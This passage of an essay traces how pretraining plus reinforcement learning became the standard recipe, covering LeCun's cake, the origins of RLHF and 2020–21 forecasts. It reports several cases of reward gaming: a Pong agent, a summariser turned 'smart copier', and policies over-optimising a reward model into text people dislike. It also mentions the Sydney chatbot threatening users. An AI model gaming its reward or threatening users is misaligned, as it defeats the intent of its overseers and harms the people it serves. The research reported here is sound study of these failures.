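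LeCun knew that text was ahead of images. In his October 2019 slides, he rated filling in missing words "works great!" and filling in missing parts of images "so-so". He and Misra explained the difference with a sentence about one animal chasing another across the savanna. When the missing word could be "lion" or "cheetah", a network can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It can't do that for every possible video frame, and if it has to make a single prediction, it produces a blurry average. LeCun concluded that researchers should solve video, but pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning grew out of text, which he regarded as the easy case.

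One proposal in LeCun's early slides is closer to current practice than the cherry is. He suggested giving an agent an objective with a fixed part, as a safeguard, and a learned part that would be trained to recognize what the agent's human trainers value by telling their actions from the agent's. The learned part resembles a reward model, although it learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and LeCun did not connect it with pretraining on text.

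### LeCun against the recipe

As other people built the recipe, LeCun moved further from it. In his January 2017 slides, he called generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to spot the fakes, "the key to predicting under uncertainty". By October 2019 the same heading ended in a question mark. At the 2022 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS), around the time of ChatGPT's release, he suggested abandoning generative models, along with RL and two other popular approaches. Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning* reported that when people objected, he explained that he was advising researchers who wanted machines with common sense and reasoning, and that anyone interested in applications could keep using those methods.

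LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, acknowledged that self-supervised learning "works great" but argued that generating predictions works only for text and other data made of discrete units. Two months later, in March 2024, LeCun (2024) titled a slide about models that write one token at a time "Auto-Regressive LLMs Suck !" He said they were good for first drafts and help with code, but argued that they do not really reason or plan because they perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output.

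That objection applies to a model that has to answer immediately. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before answering, and each one takes another pass through the network, so the model can do more computation on a harder problem. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, six months after LeCun's slide.

In September, LeCun (2025) nevertheless repeated that RL "requires insane amounts of trials". That is still true for a car learning on real roads. In 2019 he had said more precisely that RL works in virtual worlds that run faster than real time on many machines at once, and that no one can speed up the real world. Contest mathematics and programming turned out to be like those virtual worlds, because a computer can generate and check millions of solutions in parallel and the wrong ones hurt no one.

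LeCun still deserves credit for what he wrote in 2016, but these later opinions help to interpret it. He lost enthusiasm for generative models, so his view in 2024 isn't reliable evidence of what he thought eight years earlier. But throughout that period he proposed that agents use a world model for planning. If he had meant the cake as a plan to train a text predictor and then apply RL to it, he probably wouldn't have urged researchers to give up both parts just as the plan began to work.

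### Did reasoning models complete the cake?

In a December 2024 issue of his newsletter, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, wrote of LeCun's cake analogy that "Yann's view seems to have been right" (Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*). In this reading, self-supervised learning on internet text is the sponge, fine-tuning on examples of good replies is the icing, and RL is the cherry. Lambert's book describes RLHF as the precursor and RL for reasoning as the confirmation of the analogy. By 2026, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, he called it complete.

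Reinforcement learning, the cherry on LeCun's cake, did arrive late. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that no one had yet convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. He didn't count RLHF, because its reward model scores what people tend to like and not whether the problem has been solved. OpenAI released the first version of o1 the following month. Lambert also notes evidence that RL for reasoning became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. This fits LeCun's cake, since the pretrained model, the sponge, had to be good enough before RL could work.

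The cake's upper layers, with supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry, fit less well. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, and made R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning and RL. Lambert also doubts that RL is as small a part of training as a cherry suggests. In 2024 he reported a common reaction to o1, that the cherry might be "overperforming even Yann's predictions". In his book he calls RL a load-bearing part of training, and in his lecture he adds that with agents, RL may also account for more than a cherry's share of the computing.

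A more basic objection to Lambert's reading is that LeCun used the 2016 image to make a claim about where a learning machine gets its information, and specified no system, task or date. Lambert supplied those eight years later by matching each layer to a stage of training he already knew. If the breakthrough had instead come from a robot that watched a million hours of video, learned a few labels and then practised briefly in its own simulator, people would also have called the analogy complete. They would have had better reason to, because that robot would have been much closer to what LeCun was trying to build.

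LeCun's cake would still have been wrong if a network starting from random weights had reached general intelligence through reward alone. In 2017, the year of AlphaZero, many capable people thought the field was heading that way. LeCun disagreed, and he was right. But his prediction was about unsupervised learning, the sponge of the cake, and it would have been right even if no one had ever found a use for reinforcement learning, the cherry.

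## Did the inventors of RLHF foresee where it would lead?

RLHF's developers were trying to solve a safety problem. An RL system pursues whatever reward its designers write down, and most of what people want is very hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot might satisfy that definition and still ruin the egg. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which went better.

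Paul Christiano was then at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind. In their experiments, a simulated robot or a player of Atari video games acted while a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned to score every moment of behaviour in a way that would explain those choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

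e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two clips have total rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Chess ratings work similarly, with a difference in rating corresponding to a chance of winning.

Meanwhile, RL trained the robot to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the tennis-like game Pong but not to score them, so its rallies were very long.

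With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. It was unclear how anyone could have written a reward for a backflip, but a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

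This work contributed only a source of reward to the two-stage recipe. Its policies started from random weights, with no pretraining, and an Atari player could need thousands of hours of simulated play to become good at a game.

### RL on a pretrained GPT-2

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the random network with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. GPT-2 had already learned to predict the text of a large collection of web pages. They trained it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

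Training began with a person picking the best of four responses the model had written to a text. Offering four responses instead of two made better use of the person's time, because they had to read the text only once. In the style tasks, the text was 32 to 64 tokens long and each response added 24 more.

Next came the reward model. It started as a copy of the language model, since it has to understand language too, with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response y. If the person chose response b, the loss that training tries to reduce is

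loss = −log [ e^r(x, b) ÷ sum of e^r(x, y) over all four responses ]

(The printed formula leaves out the minus sign.) If the reward model scores the four responses 2, 1, 0 and 0, it gives the first a 61% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.49 if the person chooses the first, but if they choose the second, the loss is 1.49 and training changes the scores more.

Finally, RL trained the language model itself. Call the original model ρ and the policy π, which starts as a copy of ρ. The policy's reward for a response was

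R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after text x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It is zero for a response whose probability has not changed, and it grows as the policy makes a response more likely than the original model did. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

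Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that earns the most under this reward, in which each response's probability is proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). In an invented example with β = 0.1, the value they used for news articles, the original model usually writes a dull summary and sometimes a good one. Once in a billion attempts, it writes a string of gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores highest.

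| Response | Original probability ρ | Reward r | ρ × e^(r/β) | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull summary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Good summary | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.01 | 69% |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 1.0 | 0.00002 | 0.0008% |

The good summary becomes about seven times as likely as before. The gibberish becomes thousands of times as likely but still appears only about once in 130,000 attempts. At these probabilities, R is 0.107 for all three responses, so the policy gains nothing by shifting further towards any one of them. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring policy would write gibberish every time.

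Something close to this happened when Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty while training a model to write text that an automatic classifier would rate as positive. The model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on the kind of text the original model writes, and its scores mean little on other text. In the style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, while the raters judged only its style.

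A programming error showed how much of the pretrained model survives this kind of training. A change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy learned to produce the responses that people would like least while staying close to natural language. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model was answering every prompt, however innocent, with fluent sexually explicit text.

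Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of the penalty from work on music and dialogue by Natasha Jaques and others. The drift penalty in DeepSeek-R1 serves the same purpose.

### Smart copiers

The style tasks needed little human feedback. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the new model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, according to the paper's results table, or 86% according to its introduction. For descriptive writing the figure was 86%. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons were no better. Each comparison was a choice among four responses, which supplies at most two bits, so 5,000 comparisons contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. GPT-2 could already write cheerful prose, and people only had to teach it when to do so.

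The summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results were odd. The percentages below are how often raters preferred the model's summary to the alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

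Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model beat human writers almost every time, but it was not a great summariser, since it lost to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers found that it had become a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and its skill lay in skipping greetings and other unimportant openings. Copying did keep it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of its summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on human summaries. But the model had learned what the raters rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater in a hurry can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the source.

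The GPT-2 experiments pass the first two of the seven tests, a year before Polu and Sutskever's theorem prover did. The model first learned to predict a broad body of text, and RL then changed the same network. The experiments also used language and named a source of reward. But they included nothing like written-out reasoning, and the RL mostly selected a writing style that the model already had.

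### Better summaries, whole books and a browser

Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI extended the method to larger models and harder tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first worked on the quality of the human judgements. They trained raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. They then trained models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model, on the Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

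This time the results were good. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RL to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the advantage came from the RL models writing longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of its comparisons after a correction for length. The models also summarised news articles well, although they hadn't been fine-tuned on any news.

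Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of too much RL. As they let the policy drift further from its starting point, its summaries improved at first. Then people began to like the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. This limits how much RL a given reward model can support, as DeepSeek later found with R1. It is probably one reason RL grew so large only after developers turned to checkable rewards.

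A reward model also fails if people can't judge the work, and few raters would read a whole novel to grade a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-3 summarise short sections, then summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters judged one step at a time, with the model's earlier summaries to help them. The final summaries often missed important details, and only about 5% matched the quality of human ones, but the experiment showed that people could supervise a task too long for them to check directly.

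The system closest to present-day agents appeared in December 2021, just before the cut-off. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and questions from a Reddit forum. The model searched, followed links, scrolled and saved quotations, then wrote an answer with references. It first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. A reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons of answers, and RL then trained the browsing and the writing together.

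RL helped a little. Raters preferred the largest RL model's answers to those of the same model without RL 58% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. A simpler method did better. The model without RL wrote 64 answers, the reward model picked the best, and raters preferred that answer to a single attempt 68% of the time. Adding RL to this method brought no significant benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their best system. Raters preferred that system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

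At the end of 2021, the laboratory with the most experience of RL on language models had just published a browsing agent that worked best without it. Anyone who predicted then that RL would become a major stage of training had to discount the most recent evidence. But the same experiment also gave some reason to expect this, because it showed that a model gives better answers when allowed more computation for each question. Reasoning models also use extra computation, although they spend it on one long attempt instead of 64 short ones.

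This line of work led to InstructGPT in March 2022, after the cut-off. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three steps (demonstrations, a reward model and RL) to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Requests to write something made up 46% of these prompts, and requests for summaries only 4%. Raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that same GPT-3 85% of the time.

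InstructGPT passes the first four tests, which makes it the first general-purpose version of the recipe in this line of work. It is less clear whether its RL counts as large under the sixth test. Those percentages combine the effects of the demonstrations and the RL, and measure whether people liked the responses, not whether the model could solve harder problems. RL made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary next-word training into the RL stage.

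### What did they expect?

Christiano worked on this research from the robot paper to InstructGPT, and his writing from before it began is the best evidence of what he thought it was for. In November 2016, seven months before the robot paper, he published an essay about "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that this would happen, and that developers would then most likely train the system by RL. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

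These forecasts give a probability and a time period, so they pass the seventh test. They were also bold for 2016, when many researchers would have said that general AI needed several new ideas. Christiano expected large-scale RL, but the essay describes no earlier stage in which a network learns to predict text, so it fails the first test.

His argument also did not require him to think prosaic AGI was likely. He recommended working on it because researchers could begin at once with methods they already had, and because the work would matter most if powerful AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of safety research was about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Someone who accepts this reasoning will prepare for prosaic AGI even if it has only a one in ten chance of happening. In the same essay, he complained that there was no way to make RL carry out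 human wishes instead of maximising some easily calculated number, and the robot experiments were a first attempt to develop one.

In 2018 Christiano described in more detail the kind of powerful AI he had in mind. He called it a benchmark, meaning an unsafe design that any safer one would have to match in performance. It consisted of three systems trained in parallel: one predicted what the AI would observe, a second learned from human judgements how good an outcome was, and a third chose actions using a search like AlphaZero's. The design has all the components of the later method, but its predictor supplies forecasts to a separate decision-maker, as in LeCun's agents, so it fails the second test. Christiano had several such benchmarks in mind and did not present this one as a prediction. Still, it suggests that a year before the GPT-2 experiments he did not regard a language model trained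 further by RL as the obvious form of powerful AI.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) considered a broader range of tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They noted that RL can in principle describe nearly every economically valuable task people do on a computer, from answering emails to software engineering and running a business. This is a good description of what AI companies now train agents to do. They wanted to train a reward model on the user's judgements and use it to train an agent. For work too complex for people to judge unaided, they proposed having agents trained this way help them evaluate the next agent.

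The proposal assumes that a network can learn what users want and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues wrote that success was "not guaranteed" and that readers should not take the paper for a plan. The paper clearly passes the third and fourth tests. But most of what it discusses doesn't depend on neural networks, let alone pretrained ones, so the two-stage recipe is at most one way of carrying out the proposal.

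They also thought that practical tasks such as software engineering "do not come readily equipped with a reward function", unlike games. This is true of much of an engineer's job, but software tests supply a reward for part of it. DeepSeek and others built their largest RL stages on rewards of that kind.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" comes closest to forecasting the whole recipe. Its abstract describes reward learning for language as "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks", which links a pretrained language model, RL and useful work in general. That was in 2019, when the team's best summariser mostly copied from the text it was summarising. Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for continuing. The first was capability, because imitation alone lets errors build up, as Ranzato's team had pointed out, and automatic scores are too crude to optimise.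 The second was safety. Christiano and his co-author Geoffrey Irving had proposed more ambitious methods for supervising powerful AI, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. These methods depend on people and machines discussing complicated questions, which they can do only in language.

As part of the capability argument, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that "if we want RL fine-tuning we need human data too", a prediction that turned out to be too narrow. It has held up well for dialogue, their main example, but not for mathematics and code. Only a year later, Polu and Sutskever, at the same company, trained a language model on the results of a proof checker.

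In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues went a little further. They expected their method to work for any task in which people can compare results, and gave dialogue, translation, question answering and music as examples. They also wrote that as AI systems grew more capable, their mistakes would become more serious and harder to spot. They assumed that such systems would come and wanted a way to control them, but did not say that RL on a language model would produce them.

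None of these texts forecasts that RL on a pretrained model will lead to general AI. The authors proposed the combination, built it and showed that it worked because they thought it likely enough that powerful AI would be trained by reward, and they wanted the reward to reflect what people value. They had to be right about that problem, but they didn't need to foresee the whole recipe. Ajeya Cotra made the connection explicit in 2022 by using human feedback as the baseline method in a scenario about transformative AI.

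### Forecasting one's own work

An engineer who correctly predicts that developers will adopt a method, then spends four years developing it, has shown less foresight than a bystander who made the same prediction. The prediction may have come true only because of the engineer's work. This problem applies to everyone in this line of research, and Christiano has discussed it more openly than most.

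Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021 (Filan, 2021). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He wrote that he first posted on the subject in 2015, and that even then he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this method to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. He worked on RLHF partly to give others something concrete to improve.

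Christiano recalls that he wanted to use language models from the beginning. In the middle of 2017, Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype on an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. By Christiano's account, Irving was more convinced that language models were the right place to test these ideas, and in 2018 Irving started the larger team that produced the GPT-2 results. These recollections date from 2023, so they don't count on the seven tests, but they make it less likely that the move to pretrained models in 2019 was an accident.

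Christiano's main defence was that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He pointed to John Schulman, the OpenAI researcher whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would have come up with RLHF or something equally good on his own. If so, an outsider could have predicted that the field would adopt RLHF, and its inventors only changed when that happened. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

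Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where Christiano published the post, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He said Anthropic was the only other laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He added that Schulman was also interested in safety, so his example doesn't show what people without that interest would have done. On this view, the people who foresaw RLHF were largely responsible for its development.

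Much of the argument was about how much RL had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought that fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the free and simple chat page mattered more. He compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and saw only modest differences, although only the later model had RL against a reward model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had trained the earlier model on the outputs that its reviewers rated highest. As one commenter pointed out, this was also RL by the standard that counts GPT-f's training on its own checked proofs as RL. The two models may also have been pretrained differently.

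Habryka's best example came a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. We can't tell from the OpenAI models or Sydney how much difference RL made, because in both cases more than one thing changed at once.

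Other research from the time gives Christiano some support. During the GPT-2 experiments, a separate group led by Florian Böhm trained a reward function on human ratings of summaries and used it for RL, and Jaques and her colleagues were doing something similar with dialogue. Other people could clearly have developed the idea. It is much less certain that any of them would have applied it to a model the size of GPT-3 by early 2022. Few organisations had the money and computing this required, and they would also have needed a reason to commit them to it.

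The inventors of RLHF had less influence on the recipe that developers adopted from 2024 on than they had on ChatGPT. R1-Zero, for example, learned from checks of its answers rather than from human ratings. OpenAI's work on RLHF did show that RL can train a large language model without ruining it, and later developers used that result. But in January 2023 Christiano wrote that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, that RLHF would become more important with time, and that it did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. He was defending himself against a charge of having sped AI up, so he had a reason to play down the effect. Even so, nothing in his post suggests he foresaw what OpenAI would do with RL 20 months later in o1.

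His predictions about his own projects also show that people can be wrong about what they are building. He had planned to finish the language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more advanced method by the end of that year. He estimates that both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He had also expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He now thinks his estimate of the model size they needed was off by a factor of about a hundred.

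## How common was this expectation in 2020 and 2021?

A correct forecast is less impressive if most informed people already believed it. The best time to check is after May 2020, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could translate, do simple arithmetic and unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its prompt. People who followed the field now had to judge how much more text prediction could achieve and what, if anything, RL would add.

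### Gwern Branwen's question

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes on his own website, answered at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that developers can make simple neural networks more intelligent by adding parameters, data and computing power, without any new theory of intelligence. He had been sceptical of it for years and had expected the benefits of size to tail off before GPT-3.

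Much of the essay explains why prediction should lead to understanding. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and how they go together reduces it to about 2. People need about 0.7. The last errors are rare but show gaps in understanding, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer. Gwern calculated that a network that always chose the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle would save less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed between "he" and "she". So a tiny improvement in prediction could reflect a large improvement in understanding.

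He also extrapolated from OpenAI's finding that prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as the amount of computing C rises:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing would give 1.24. Gwern guessed that a person's loss would be about half of GPT-3's, and by the formula a network would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing to match it. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would use that much computing in 2027, though he noted that most people expected the trend to break down soon. If developers instead waited for costs to fall, the price would drop to about $1 billion by 2038. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. It covers only prediction, and he put no date on anything that involved RL.

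Gwern gives RL much less space. He wrote that GPT was a big part of general AI but not the whole picture. Borrowing LeCun's image, he added that "it looks like the cake layers are finally rising". He expected large predictive models to become vital components that could be "plugged into" other systems to supply knowledge of the world, and he thought the lack of such models had held back RL and robotics. Such a component might only advise a separate agent, which would fail the second test. Elsewhere he described OpenAI's strategy as a bet on running simple RL algorithms such as PPO, which OpenAI used in its human feedback work, "on top of" large networks such as transformers. He didn't say whether those networks would be pretrained.

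Gwern came closest to describing the recipe in a single long question. He asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would soon talk casually about schemes that seemed far-fetched in 2020. His example was a multimodal transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data and then on some supervised examples. It would be the backbone of an RL agent that practised thousands of tasks at once, including coding. The agent would also plan like MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead. In October 2025 Gwern added "Roughly, yes" in brackets after the question.

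| Gwern's example | What developers built |
|---|---|
| 100 times GPT-3's size | DeepSeek-V3-Base has about four times as many parameters and uses only a fraction of them for each token |
| 100 times the data | V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50 times GPT-3's 300 billion |
| Video, photos, documents and robotics as well as text | Partly true of the leading commercial models, but R1 learned from text |
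| Bidirectional, so the network sees the text on both sides of a gap | No, the models predict from left to right |
| Some supervised learning | Yes |
| Backbone of an RL agent | Yes, the pretrained network became the policy |
| MuZero-like planning | No, reasoning models try out alternatives in written text, without a separate simulator or search tree |
| Thousands of tasks, such as coding | Yes |

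Gwern's errors are mostly about the design of the network and the agent. He has the order of training right, the tasks are broad, and the RL is clearly large-scale. A "backbone" normally means the main body of a network, which can keep changing during training, so the example probably passes the second test too. Gwern named no source of reward, although coding suggests one, and he did not expect the agent to write out its reasoning.

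However, "Roughly, yes" is generous, because Gwern asked whether there would be an arms race and did not say that anyone would build the agent. In fact, he wrote in the same essay that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy after GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He thought Google and DeepMind had the money, hardware and people but lacked the vision. Within two years both had trained language models larger than GPT-3. Gwern described the recipe unusually well in 2020, but he underestimated how soon other companies would want anything like it.

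### OpenAI's house view

Gwern credited the conviction behind this picture to Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI, and presented it as rare elsewhere. He was combative, but he had good evidence for its rarity. Five months after GPT-3, the largest comparable model announced by any other organisation was Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

At the end of 2020, OpenAI's chief scientist published a short forecast, *Ilya Sutskever*, in the newsletter The Batch (Sutskever, 2020). He expected the best models of 2021 to make those of 2020 look "dull and simple-minded". Language models would learn from images as well as text, which should make them smarter. OpenAI would also use RLHF to make them reliable enough that people wouldn't need to check or edit their output. He saw the combination as "a path to models that are more powerful but also more trustworthy".

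Sutskever's forecast passes the first four tests, and it has a date. It fails the sixth because he expected the extra ability to come mainly from more and richer data. He expected RL to shape behaviour, and it appealed to him because it needed only "a relatively modest number of human interactions". He had considered a bigger role for RL in September, when he and Polu suggested that their theorem prover could keep improving by training on its own checked proofs. So by the end of 2020 he had publicly backed, in separate texts, both sources of reward that DeepSeek later combined in R1. He was also OpenAI's chief scientist, so he could direct his staff to do the work he was predicting.

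Amodei's claim is older but harder to check. Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel (2026) in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, while at OpenAI. It argued that clever methods matter little compared with about seven things. Four of them were the amount of computing, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. Two more kept the calculations numerically stable. The last was an objective that could "scale to the moon", and Amodei's two examples were predicting text and reaching goals through RL.

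If Amodei remembers correctly, he had put pretraining and reinforcement learning on one list of objectives that scale before GPT-2 existed. But listing them together is not the same as proposing that a developer use one and then the other on the same network. He says researchers at the time were pursuing language models, robotics, reasoning and game-playing as separate projects. When Patel asked him what the scaling hypothesis now was, Amodei said the change was "a pre-training phase and then an RL phase on top of that." He also said he might not have predicted that coding would become so important.

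The document's date is uncertain too. Amodei recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but GPT-1 came out in 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the interview, considers whether he was rewriting his past views to fit what happened and concludes that he was not. That conclusion seems likely to be right, since Amodei co-authored both the 2017 robot experiments and the GPT-2 experiments with human feedback. Even so, a recollection nine years later can't pass any of the seven tests. Amodei also told Patel that when he first saw language models improve with scale, in 2019, he gave the idea only about a 50% chance of being right.

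### Language as a help to RL

Before GPT-3, some RL researchers had already suggested that language models could help RL agents. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) pointed out that RL agents needed millions or billions of interactions to learn a task and often failed when the task changed slightly. People had already written down much of the knowledge these agents lacked. For example, an agent in a video game has to learn by trial and error that a key opens a door, but a network trained on enough text already associates keys with locks. The survey suggested that self-supervised learning on general text might "help to initialize RL agents".

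Initialising an agent this way means starting its policy from pretrained weights, so the suggestion passes the first two tests. It came out three months before Ziegler and colleagues applied RL to GPT-2. But Luketina and colleagues were thinking mainly of agents that follow instructions, navigate simulated rooms or play games. Most of the experiments they reviewed used artificial sentences built from templates, because RL needed so many attempts that researchers couldn't collect enough real ones. Text was a source of hints for an agent whose main task was something else, whereas in R1 the language model is the agent. Luketina and colleagues also called for research without predicting that it would lead to general AI.

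Two years later, four prominent RL researchers made a much more ambitious case that hardly involved text. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from an agent maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals, and nobody needs to train these abilities separately. Their main evidence was AlphaZero, which had learned openings, tactics and endgames from only wins and losses. They conjectured that powerful RL agents in complex environments offered "a complete pathway" to general AI.

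David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-authors granted that large language models had achieved significant success by predicting text, but argued that prediction might not be enough by itself. A salesperson, for example, uses language to get a result, and someone dealing with a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains. This is a reasonable argument for adding RL to a language model, but they used it to argue that language itself could come from the pursuit of reward.

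Their theory does not rule out pretraining. They left open how to build the agent and accepted that a designer might give it some knowledge in advance. But they expected such knowledge to be limited in practice "by the difficulty of constructing useful prior knowledge". Pretraining had largely removed that difficulty a year before the paper came out, since GPT-3 had acquired a great deal of useful knowledge without anyone constructing it by hand. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputed the hypothesis, but its objection was to using a single number as the reward.

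"Reward is enough" is good evidence that the two-stage recipe was not the consensus in 2021, because the paper's authors were at the centre of the field. Richard Sutton, one of the four, had even written a well-known essay favouring general methods that use more computing. Sutton was still unconvinced by language models when Patel interviewed him in 2025. In Patel's paraphrase, he objected that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

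### Prediction without RL

Other people took GPT-3 as a reason to do without RL. Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, was one of the clearest. Jang (2021), in *Just Ask for Generalization*, called networks trained on examples "excellent data sponges" and RL a poor one. He asked readers to imagine a robot learning millions of tasks. To measure its success rate on a single task to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 attempts, and RL has to estimate, over and over, which small changes would raise the success rate across all the tasks. Jang put the extra cost of RL, compared with copying an expert, at roughly

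number of attempts ∝ H(s₀) × H(a)

where H(s₀) measures the variety of situations in which the robot might start and H(a) the variety of actions it might take.

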